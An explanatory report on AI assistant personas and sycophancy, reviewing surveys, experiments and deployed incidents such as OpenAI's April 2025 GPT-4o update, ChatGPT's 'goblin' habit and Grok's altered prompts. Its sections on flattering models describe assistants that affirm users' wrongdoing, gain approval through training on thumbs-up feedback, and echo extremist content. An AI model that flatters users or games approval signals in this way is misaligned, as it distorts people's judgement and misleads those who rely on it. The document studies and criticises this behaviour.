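Some older collections of human preferences came from very few people. One with 169,352 comparisons had only 115 raters, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 Kirk and colleagues released a broader collection called PRISM (unrelated to the routing system of the same name), in which 1,500 people compared answers from 21 models. But only one person rated the answers to each question, so the data can't show how two people would choose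 between the same answers.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 adults in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, with four possible answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prepared the other three to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle.

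The analysis used two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival, which emphasises economic and physical security, to self-expression, which emphasises individual autonomy. The researchers give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, while others would rather hear that healing takes time.

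Answers at the secular or self-expression end scored 1, balanced answers 0.5 and answers at the opposite end 0. Each person's position on a scale was the average score of the answers they chose. In all five countries, positions clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

The researchers also tested 21 models on the same requests, and the models varied much less. Nearly all their answers in English leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. To measure how many people this range covered, the researchers took the models' lowest score on each scale. Only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

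That figure probably understates how many people are content with existing models, because the main analysis excluded every case where a participant preferred Llama's default answer. The survey may also overstate how much people disagree, because each person chose only about seven answers per scale. With so few choices, someone picking at random among the three prepared answers would score at least 0.2 from the middle about a quarter of the time.

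The models' leaning also depended on the language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. So a single assistant may present somewhat different values to users of different languages, even when no one has chosen a persona for them.

Zhang and colleagues designed their answers to differ in values, so the survey can't show how much of users' disagreement is about style or facts. If a survey found that users disagreed about facts, that would be a reason to explain the evidence better rather than offer two answers.

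### Whether one model can cover the range

Models can express a wider range of values than they usually do. When Zhang and colleagues collected four separate answers to the same request from a model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When they instead asked for all four answers at once and told the model to represent diverse values, without naming any, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

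If none of the four answers on offer suits a religious user, a company can't learn that preference from the user's choice. In the researchers' tests, models trained on choices between ordinary answers barely moved towards the intended values. A GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model to the original only about half the time, no better than chance. When the answers were deliberately varied, the judge preferred the trained model in around 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o had also made the choices used in training, so the tests show that a model can learn such preferences, but not that human users would be happier with the result.

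Zhang and colleagues used the same method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the five countries. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. Raters explained their choices for 44% of the comparisons. Sorting those explanations into style, values and facts would help show which kind of disagreement is most common.

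Models also offer a narrow range of approaches to personal advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared people's replies to 1,280 situations posted on Reddit with answers from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It sorted the replies into five approaches. A "Healer" comforts the person and a "Stoic" challenges them, and both help them make a realistic decision. An "Enabler" comforts them without helping them decide realistically, a "Doomer" is harsh and offers no way forward, and a "Technician" gives neutral, practical help.

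Healer replies made up 46.2% of the human advice and between 91.3% and 99.8% of each model's. The researchers summarised the variety with an effective number of approaches:

effective number = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of replies that use approach i. The result is 1 if every reply takes the same approach and 5 if all five are equally common. People scored 3.87, and the models scored between 1.01 and 1.45. A small model sorted the replies, and using a different one changed the size of the gap but not its direction. Reddit communities had favoured the human replies, so these replies show what those communities liked and weren't necessarily good advice.

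The human variety came partly from differences in situation. The same person may need comfort in a crisis and, within a month, a challenge when in denial. A single assistant could therefore offer much of the missing range by adapting to each situation, as the adaptive models in the warmth experiments did with tone. Giving each user a permanently gentle or blunt persona might serve them worse.

### How agreeable models affect judgement

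An assistant that always reassures people may leave them worse off even if they like it. The best-known evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. They first compared 11 models with human advisers on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Human advisers approved of the user's action | Models approved |
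|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for general advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions | no comparison | 47% |

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit posts, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply was that people are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

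Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did. According to Stanford University (2026), this figure covers the general advice and the Reddit posts, where the gaps were 48 and 51 percentage points, so the 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did on general advice.

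The general advice requests give the clearest comparison, though the rates count only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model was 885 of 3,027. The Reddit result is harder to interpret. The models had to give a verdict and nothing else, and the researchers included only posts where Reddit's verdict went against the writer, so a model answering at random would also have sided with the writer half the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

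The researchers then tested the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a single reply, which either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit community that it was wrong. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, all participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the difference that an approving reply or chatbot made, in points:

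| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

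Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and said they were more likely to return to the model with similar questions. They also had more trust in the approving model's ability and integrity, and many described it as "objective" or "fair". In an earlier version of the article with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants mentioned objectivity about as often whether the model approved or disapproved, so they showed little sign of noticing that it was biased in their favour.

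In the experiment that varied the stated author, participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much. Labelling a flattering persona as AI may therefore make people trust it less without reducing its influence on their judgement.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, the disapproving model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference must come from people who became less sure of themselves after a scolding, but without a neutral version the experiments can't show how much.

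It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. The researchers asked for ambiguous cases, and no crowd judged them, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The live chat is better evidence that a model can change how people see their own lives, but the experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence that approval misleads people, because the replies there moved people away from a verdict that many others had reached.

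### When tone matters and when it doesn't

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, half the participants read a reply that sounded like a close friend, and the other half read the same content in a neutral, machine-like tone. The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Their answers depended instead on whether the reply took their side. So a friendly persona need not distort people's judgement if its verdict stays the same, although the earlier training experiments suggest that keeping it the same takes deliberate effort.

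Tone can still affect whether people notice a mistake. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study from Penn State and the University of Georgia in which people were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the information helped people become more sceptical. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who changed the wording of a reply to a personal dispute, whereas this study varied how conversational the chatbot was when it gave false information.

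PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants discussed political subjects such as gun control with an agreeable or disagreeable chatbot, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. To separate the effects of flattery and evidence, a later experiment had some chatbots give facts to support their side, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People also tended to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased.

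That suggests a persona does more harm by selecting evidence than by complimenting the user. If a user is convinced that antibiotics cure colds, calling their question sensible does little harm, but listing true stories about people who took antibiotics and recovered would do more, because it would seem to confirm the belief.

### Enjoyment and learning

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"; Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in Computers in Human Behavior in 2026. Each of 438 participants chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's view, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings.

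People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again than people who talked to the challenging one. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The default chatbot had about the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and the effort people put into their replies.

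Lee gives the direction of these results but not their size, so the trade-off could be large or small. Participants may have written more because they thought harder, or only because they were defending themselves. They reported their own learning, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone made a better decision. The participants had one conversation about one kind of problem, and people might come to value a challenging assistant after using it for longer.

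The result for the default chatbot matters most here, because it means that a company offering a single assistant hasn't avoided the problem of flattery. If the default already validates people, adding a more challenging persona would give users something they don't currently have. It is doubtful that they would choose it, since the people who tried the challenging chatbot were less keen to return. However, Caddy (2026), in *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, describes disliking the constant praise that some other users love.

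Lee argues that users share the blame with companies, because models learn from the answers people reward. But users who reward a pleasant answer have not necessarily asked for a less honest one. Lee recognises this in recommending that users choose how much an assistant challenges them, but that restrained agreement be the default for counselling and major decisions.

Such a default seems technically possible. Lee describes a simulation in which researchers at Georgia Tech ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs merely to please the user reduced the answers that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. Having the models also check their own answers raised the reduction to 77%. No real users took part, so the simulation doesn't show that anyone would be better off.

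Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group (about 80 people) had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey doesn't show how many of those decisions were bad.

### Trials that measure wellbeing

A direct test of tailoring would measure people's personalities and randomly assign each person a matching assistant, a clashing one or the default. Weeks later, it would compare their work, learning or wellbeing. The wellbeing trials here tested other things, such as a supportive manner, access to information about the user, or a structured exercise, so they give only indirect evidence about matching.

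beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* summarises the trial with the clearest null result. The trial was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before they began, and involved 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students chatted with a supportive chatbot, texted a first-year student they didn't know or wrote a short journal entry. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how the chatbot, Sam, listened, validated feelings and checked in on the students like a caring friend.

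Texting a stranger reduced loneliness more than talking to Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Sam made no detectable difference to loneliness, though the trial doesn't rule out a small benefit. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 99 students. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but would often miss a smaller one. The trial also tested only one fixed character. A chatbot that suited each student might have done better, but texting a randomly chosen stranger helped, which suggests that a good match matters less than having another person to talk to.

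Information about the user may not be enough either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a trial of eight advice chatbots that differed in how strongly their instructions emphasised safety, whether their advice was practical or general, and whether they had access to the user's demographic details and questionnaire answers. A control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies and interests. People readily followed the advice, but it did not improve their wellbeing. This overall result could hide a small benefit from the personalised versions, but it shows that even a change in behaviour is an unreliable sign of benefit.

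*Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life* reports a preregistered experiment with 2,922 people. Four chatbots each led participants through an exercise from psychological research: savouring good experiences, expressing gratitude, reflecting on what gives life meaning, or retelling their life story as a hero's journey. Compared with a control chatbot, all four improved a broad range of wellbeing measures, including life satisfaction, anxiety and low mood.

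None of the four matched its manner to the user's personality. All four included a structured activity, which Sam's general support lacked, so the activity may explain the benefit. But the two trials also differed in participants, length and outcomes, and loneliness in a first semester may be harder to change than mood. A better comparison would offer the same exercise in several personalities and test whether matching the user's personality added any benefit.

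### What these trials can't show

Most of the trials of agreeable chatbots lasted one conversation. That is long enough to change a rating, but not to show whether people repair a friendship, become dependent on the assistant or learn to discount its praise. A small effect could grow with daily use or disappear as people get used to the assistant. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intention to apologise, and some who intended to may never have done so.

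Self-reports have a different weakness, since an assistant that makes people feel wise may raise their ratings of how much they learned without teaching them anything. Researchers can measure learning by testing what people remember a month later, and they can measure the quality of work by having outsiders grade it without knowing which assistant was used. Wellbeing is harder to measure without self-reports because it consists partly of how people feel, but researchers can at least measure it long after the conversation.

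Payment also changes who takes part and why. In the live-chat experiment, participants received $4 for a 20-minute survey and had to finish the conversation even if they disliked the chatbot, whereas ordinary users can leave. A trial may therefore overstate the benefit of a challenging assistant, because some ordinary users would leave before it could help them. It could also understate the benefit, since someone with a pressing problem may take a challenge more seriously than someone paid to recall an old argument.

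### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute for benefit

Companies usually collect ratings just after a person has read an answer, before its consequences are known. Someone who asks whether they were wrong to snap at their sister can judge at once whether the reply was kind, but may not know whether it was good advice until they see how the sister reacts the following week. Users also can't easily rate what an answer leaves out. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approving replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet people rated them higher in quality.

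In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue that maximising personalisation through user feedback will "almost inevitably" produce sycophancy. The evidence supports this concern but doesn't quite show that sycophancy is inevitable, because much depends on what developers ask people to rate. Kumar and colleagues asked people with experience of giving advice to rank replies twice, once by what the advice seeker would want now and once by what would help them make progress, even if it was less comforting.

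In the first study, 178 people compared Olmo 3 7B, a small model, with versions trained to imitate human advice. The tuned versions challenged people more often, but they did it badly. When the original human reply had been constructively challenging, 57% to 68% of the tuned versions' replies were harsh and unhelpful. On both rankings, raters placed each tuned version above the standard model only about a quarter of the time, so a blunter persona is not necessarily more useful.

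A second study, with 159 people, tested a model trained first on those of its own replies that came closest to the human approach, and then trained further to give better advice. Raters expected this model to help more in the long term than the standard one, and ranked the two about equally on immediate preference. They also thought it more likely to cause harm. The raters were predicting how the advice would affect other people, and nobody followed the advice seekers to see what happened.

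Even a better rating becomes less reliable when developers select for it. Kumar and colleagues had one model choose the best of 64 candidate replies and a second model score the same choices. The improvement in quality was only 56% as large by the second model's scores as by the first's. The rest reflected the first model's preferences or errors. A persona trained on one user's ratings carries the same risk.

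Satisfaction matters because people ignore advice they can't stand, and sometimes comfort is all they want. But a company can't tell from satisfaction alone whether its personas help. It could randomly assign personas to consenting users and ask them about the advice a month later, including those who have stopped using the assistant.

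## What deployed assistants have shown

Companies have already tried most of these designs on the public. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's default personality, reversed the change and offered several alternatives. xAI has rewritten the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, and smaller firms have built chatbots for a single political audience. Unlike most of the experiments, these cases involve real users with something at stake. But they were not designed to answer a research question, and most became known only because something went wrong.

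An incident proves that a fault is possible, but estimating how common it is requires the number of faulty answers and the total number of answers. If 500 alarming conversations reach the press in a week when a product handles 50 million, the known rate is 1 in 100,000, but the true rate could be far higher because most users never publish their conversations. Attributing the fault to a persona also requires knowing how often it happens without that persona. Companies hold both kinds of data but rarely release them, so the most useful cases are those in which a company has explained what it changed and what happened when it reversed the change.

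### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a single default assistant's personality has changed over time. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

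OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. Each signal scores an answer for a different quality, such as correctness, safety or whether users like it, and the signals' weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

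A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen:

total score = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the combined score, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Once their share passes one third, training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

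The thumbs signal may not have caused most of the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments with user profiles found a modest average increase in sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Measuring how much each change contributed would require training versions of the model with one change removed at a time, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

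Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". ChatGPT's users were the evaluators when they rated its responses with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. Automated tests covered maths, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users but also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide. Staff experienced in designing model behaviour talked to the model. A small share of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the existing one.

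The model did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none of the formal tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test gave a misleading result even though it had a comparison group, which most incidents lack. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but the update had added thumbs-up ratings to the model's training. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is better. OpenAI needed to measure something it had not trained the model for, such as whether the model still corrected users who were wrong.

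By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

These events support both sides of the argument about a single default. The faulty character became the default for ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users within two days, but OpenAI had only one character to repair and did so within five days of starting the rollout. With fifty separately trained personas, a similar mistake might have reached far fewer people, but OpenAI could also have taken much longer to notice it.

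OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, as safety problems already could. It also promised a choice of personalities, because "a single default can't capture every preference". That is a good reason to offer different tones, but offering them doesn't address the sycophancy seen in April, since any of those personalities could be sycophantic too.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the repair lasted. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find ChatGPT as flattering as ever, but a journalist who tried five ways of drawing out flattery reached a different conclusion. Neither the complaints nor five informal tests can establish how often ChatGPT flatters users.

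### Users' protests when GPT-4o disappeared

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had become attached to the model, which The Decoder describes as known for a people-pleasing style.

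OpenAI (2026) says it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to a new model and some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI used their feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. TechRadar reported renewed anger at the decision. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model and cites a psychologist who attributed the difficulty of letting go to "feel-good hormones".

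OpenAI justified the retirement by reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand. Only paying users could choose the model after August 2025, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 0.1% is a share of them or of all users. If it is a share of all users, and one in twenty pays, then about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day. They also had to switch from the default model at least once, which many people never do. Still, even 2% is a small minority, and a loud protest doesn't show that many users agree with it.

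The episode shows that some people value an assistant's manner enough to prefer an older model to a more capable one, but not that the older model, GPT-4o, was better for them. In OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow its published rules, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The tests cover tone and personality as well as safety. By OpenAI's standard, the users who protested wanted the model that did worse. But OpenAI wrote that standard, and a user might reasonably care more about help with a novel.

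It is also unclear why the protesters objected, because they lost a warm style, a familiar tool and a creative partner all at once, and in August they had little warning. OpenAI could have tested whether the style was what mattered by moving a random group of willing users to the new model, with a prompt that imitated GPT-4o's style, and seeing whether they were content.

A persona built into one model also tends not to last long. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first of two models it had adjusted in response to GPT-4o's admirers. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone who had switched to it for its warmth could therefore use it for about four months. A company that encourages people to choose a character has to deal with users losing that character, a problem that a company selling a plain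 tool largely avoids.

### ChatGPT's preset personalities

OpenAI introduced its first preset personalities with GPT-5 in August 2025, and renamed and expanded them that November. By December users could choose from Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* describes four finer controls, including warmth and enthusiasm, that OpenAI added that month for users to apply on top of the chosen personality.

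In September 2026, OpenAI's help page listed the default and six personalities, all of the above except Nerdy. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, reports that the settings were still available in October and believes that most people have never opened them. If so, the default still matters far more than the optional personalities.

OpenAI states on the help page that a personality changes the style and tone of an answer but not what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. The personality isn't meant to affect things the user asks ChatGPT to produce, such as an email or code. An instruction in the conversation can override it, and so can a saved memory, such as a request for serious replies. A new choice of personality applies to every chat at once, including old ones.

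The page also has sample answers, which give a rough idea of whether changing the style leaves the substance unchanged in practice. Two of the questions call for a judgement. In one, a user is worried because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied, and wants to know if this is overthinking. The other is whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket.

| Personality | Is the user overthinking it? | Could a raccoon use a racket? |
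|---|---|---|
| Default | Calls the worry normal, without a clear verdict | Technically, maybe |
| Professional | Yes, probably | Might touch, hold or drag one |
| Friendly | Probably | The user could try, with little hope |
| Candid | Probably | Not really |
| Efficient | Not enough information to conclude anything | Possible but limited |
| Quirky | An hour's silence means roughly nothing | Might hold one, but using it is another matter |
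| Cynical | The silence probably has an innocent cause | Technically, the user could try |

Most of these answers are compatible, but they don't all express the same judgement. "Technically, maybe" and "not really" leave a reader with different expectations. The difference matters little for a question about a raccoon playing tennis, but it would matter if the question were whether a symptom could be serious.

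In another example, all seven personalities correctly answer that some ants farm fungi. Quirky's playful style also leads it to add a colourful factual claim, that ants were doing so while dinosaurs were still around. This is probably wrong, because genetic dating puts the origin of ant farming about 66 million years ago, close to the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. One example can't show whether Quirky makes more mistakes than Default, and the help page gives no accuracy or calibration figures for any personality. OpenAI could produce these figures cheaply by running its existing tests once for each personality.

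### A habit that spread from one personality to the rest

The history of ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, which OpenAI withdrew in March 2026, is the best public evidence on whether personas within one model stay separate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175%, and use of "gremlin" rose 52%. The models were using the creatures in metaphors, and later versions did so even more.

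OpenAI found that ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per answer as the other personalities produced. Part of the cause was the system prompt's instruction to use playful language. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher on this signal than other answers to the same problem.

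OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It then tracked the two words during training with and without that prompt. They increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so the other personalities were picking up the habit too, though from a low starting point. Reusing the model's output made the habit worse. Developers often include a model's own answers in the examples for later fine-tuning, so rewarded answers mentioning goblins ended up in the training data, and the next model learned to mention them as part of its ordinary style.

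The problem continued after OpenAI retired the personality. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did with no personality selected, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

This case is much more informative than the GPT-4o update because OpenAI compared answers with and without the persona. It casts doubt on whether a company can train a persona for the people who want it without changing everyone else's assistant. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. If rewarding a friendly persona for reassurance made the default slightly more reluctant to correct people, nobody would find that by searching for a word. OpenAI's finding doesn't prove that sycophancy would spread in the same way, but it gives companies good reason to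 retest the default whenever they train a persona.

A personality that exists only as a system prompt avoids this risk, unless the company later includes its answers in training data.

### Grok's altered instructions

Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in its own app and replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, have changes to them reviewed and monitor the bot around the clock.

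A few days later Grok produced answers that cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Its replies to users attributed this to the same unauthorised change. That may be right, but a chatbot cannot reliably explain why it produced an answer, so its explanation is weak evidence.

A worse incident followed on 8 July, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the language model, not the model itself. The update had been active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers had removed parts of the instructions one at a time to find those responsible. They identified instructions to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would.

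Two of those three instructions are about style. According to xAI, they led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce users' views, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Grok was told to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and when the post was extremist, it reflected the content too. The experiments with warm models showed a less extreme form of this link between style and content.

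xAI's method was sound, since removing one instruction at a time and rerunning the same posts gives a proper comparison. But it published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often each version produced extreme replies. Shortly before the incident, xAI had also added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed that line as the scandal grew. It switched off the bot's text replies for a time too. The end of the offensive posts therefore doesn't by itself reveal which change mattered.

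In August 2025, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that Grok's website had exposed the prompts behind several of its optional characters. In one, xAI instructed Grok to play a "crazy conspiracist" with wild theories about everything and to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. Unlike in the earlier incidents, xAI wrote this persona on purpose and users had to select it. The main concern is how the character responds when a user sincerely asks whether a vaccine is safe. The prompt shows what xAI wanted from the character, but not how it answered such questions or whether anyone believed it.

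The May and July failures came from a few lines in the instructions of a single public assistant. A company that offers only one persona avoids releasing personas designed to be conspiracy theorists, but an unauthorised edit then affects every user. Tight control over who can change the instructions matters whether a company offers one persona or many.

### Chatbots built for one political side

Some companies openly offer chatbots with a slant. The New York Times reported in November 2025 on Arya, the chatbot of the social network Gab, whose instructions describe it as an "unapologetic right-wing nationalist Christian A.I. model". The newspaper also described Enoch, whose makers promise to remove "pro-pharma bias" from its answers.

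Assistants tuned to a political viewpoint cost little to build. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to fine-tune an OpenAI model to give right-wing answers, to show how easily it could be done. He later built a left-wing counterpart. Both used models that are now very old, and a system prompt can achieve much of the same effect for almost nothing.

Some of these products are defensible. The survey in five countries found that most general-purpose assistants lean towards secular and self-expressive values, so a religious conservative who wants advice on raising children may find them unhelpful. An assistant that shares the user's values can give that advice without saying anything false. But a promise to remove "pro-pharma bias" also affects factual answers, such as whether a vaccine works.

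In August 2025 Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, launched Truth Search AI, which uses technology from the search company Perplexity. Axios found that its answers relied heavily on conservative outlets, especially Fox News, but The Washington Post found that it contradicted Trump on several points, including his claim that the 2020 election was stolen. So a product with a partisan owner and a narrow set of sources can still get disputed facts right. The choice of sources remains a concern because of the effect one-sided facts had in the experiments on agreeable chatbots.

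News reports on these chatbots quote instructions and a handful of answers, which can establish that Gab instructed its model to take a side but not whether the model changed anyone's mind. People who choose a nationalist chatbot probably held similar views already, so measuring its effect would take a trial that randomly assigned undecided people to Arya or a neutral assistant. The conspiracy trials suggest there would be an effect, but they tested persuasion aimed at one belief, not months of ordinary use.

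### What developers allow to vary

In *Claude's Character* (2024), which set out its early thinking, Anthropic rejected three ways for Claude to deal with people who hold different values. Adopting the views of whoever is talking would be "pandering and insincere". Training the model to hold middle-of-the-road views would still impose one political and moral outlook. Claiming to have no views would mislead people, because models pick up leanings in training whether or not their developers intend it.

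Anthropic chose instead to train Claude to be open about its leanings, curious about other people's views, and willing to disagree. Claude wrote several replies to each test message and ranked them by how well they fitted a list of traits. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. No humans rated the replies, so the process had no direct equivalent of the thumbs-up signal. One trait on the list was to be warm while making clear that an AI can't develop deep or lasting feelings for people. Anthropic also warned that an excessive desire to be engaging is a bad trait in a model, a year before OpenAI's update showed why. The company left open whether models should have a single coherent character or be more customisable.

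Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 lets businesses that build on Claude give it another name and personality, and lets users ask for blunter feedback or coarser language. Anthropic compares Claude to an actor, who can play many parts while keeping the same values. Claude may argue one side of a debate or play a character on request, because its honesty rules apply only to sincere statements. But no one may use a persona to make Claude abandon its principles, and Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should be balanced by default on contested political questions, but where the evidence is clear it should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

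OpenAI has moved towards general principles too. Its Model Spec used to set a default style, which it described as warm, empathetic and helpful. The version of 29 October 2026 dropped most of the rules on style and began calling the model GPT instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

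According to Newsroom America's summary, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz points out that "love humanity" and "be curious" were among the sections OpenAI removed or cut back, and objects that these are not matters of style. His objection is reasonable, because a company that treats a value as style has in effect decided that the value may vary between users or disappear.

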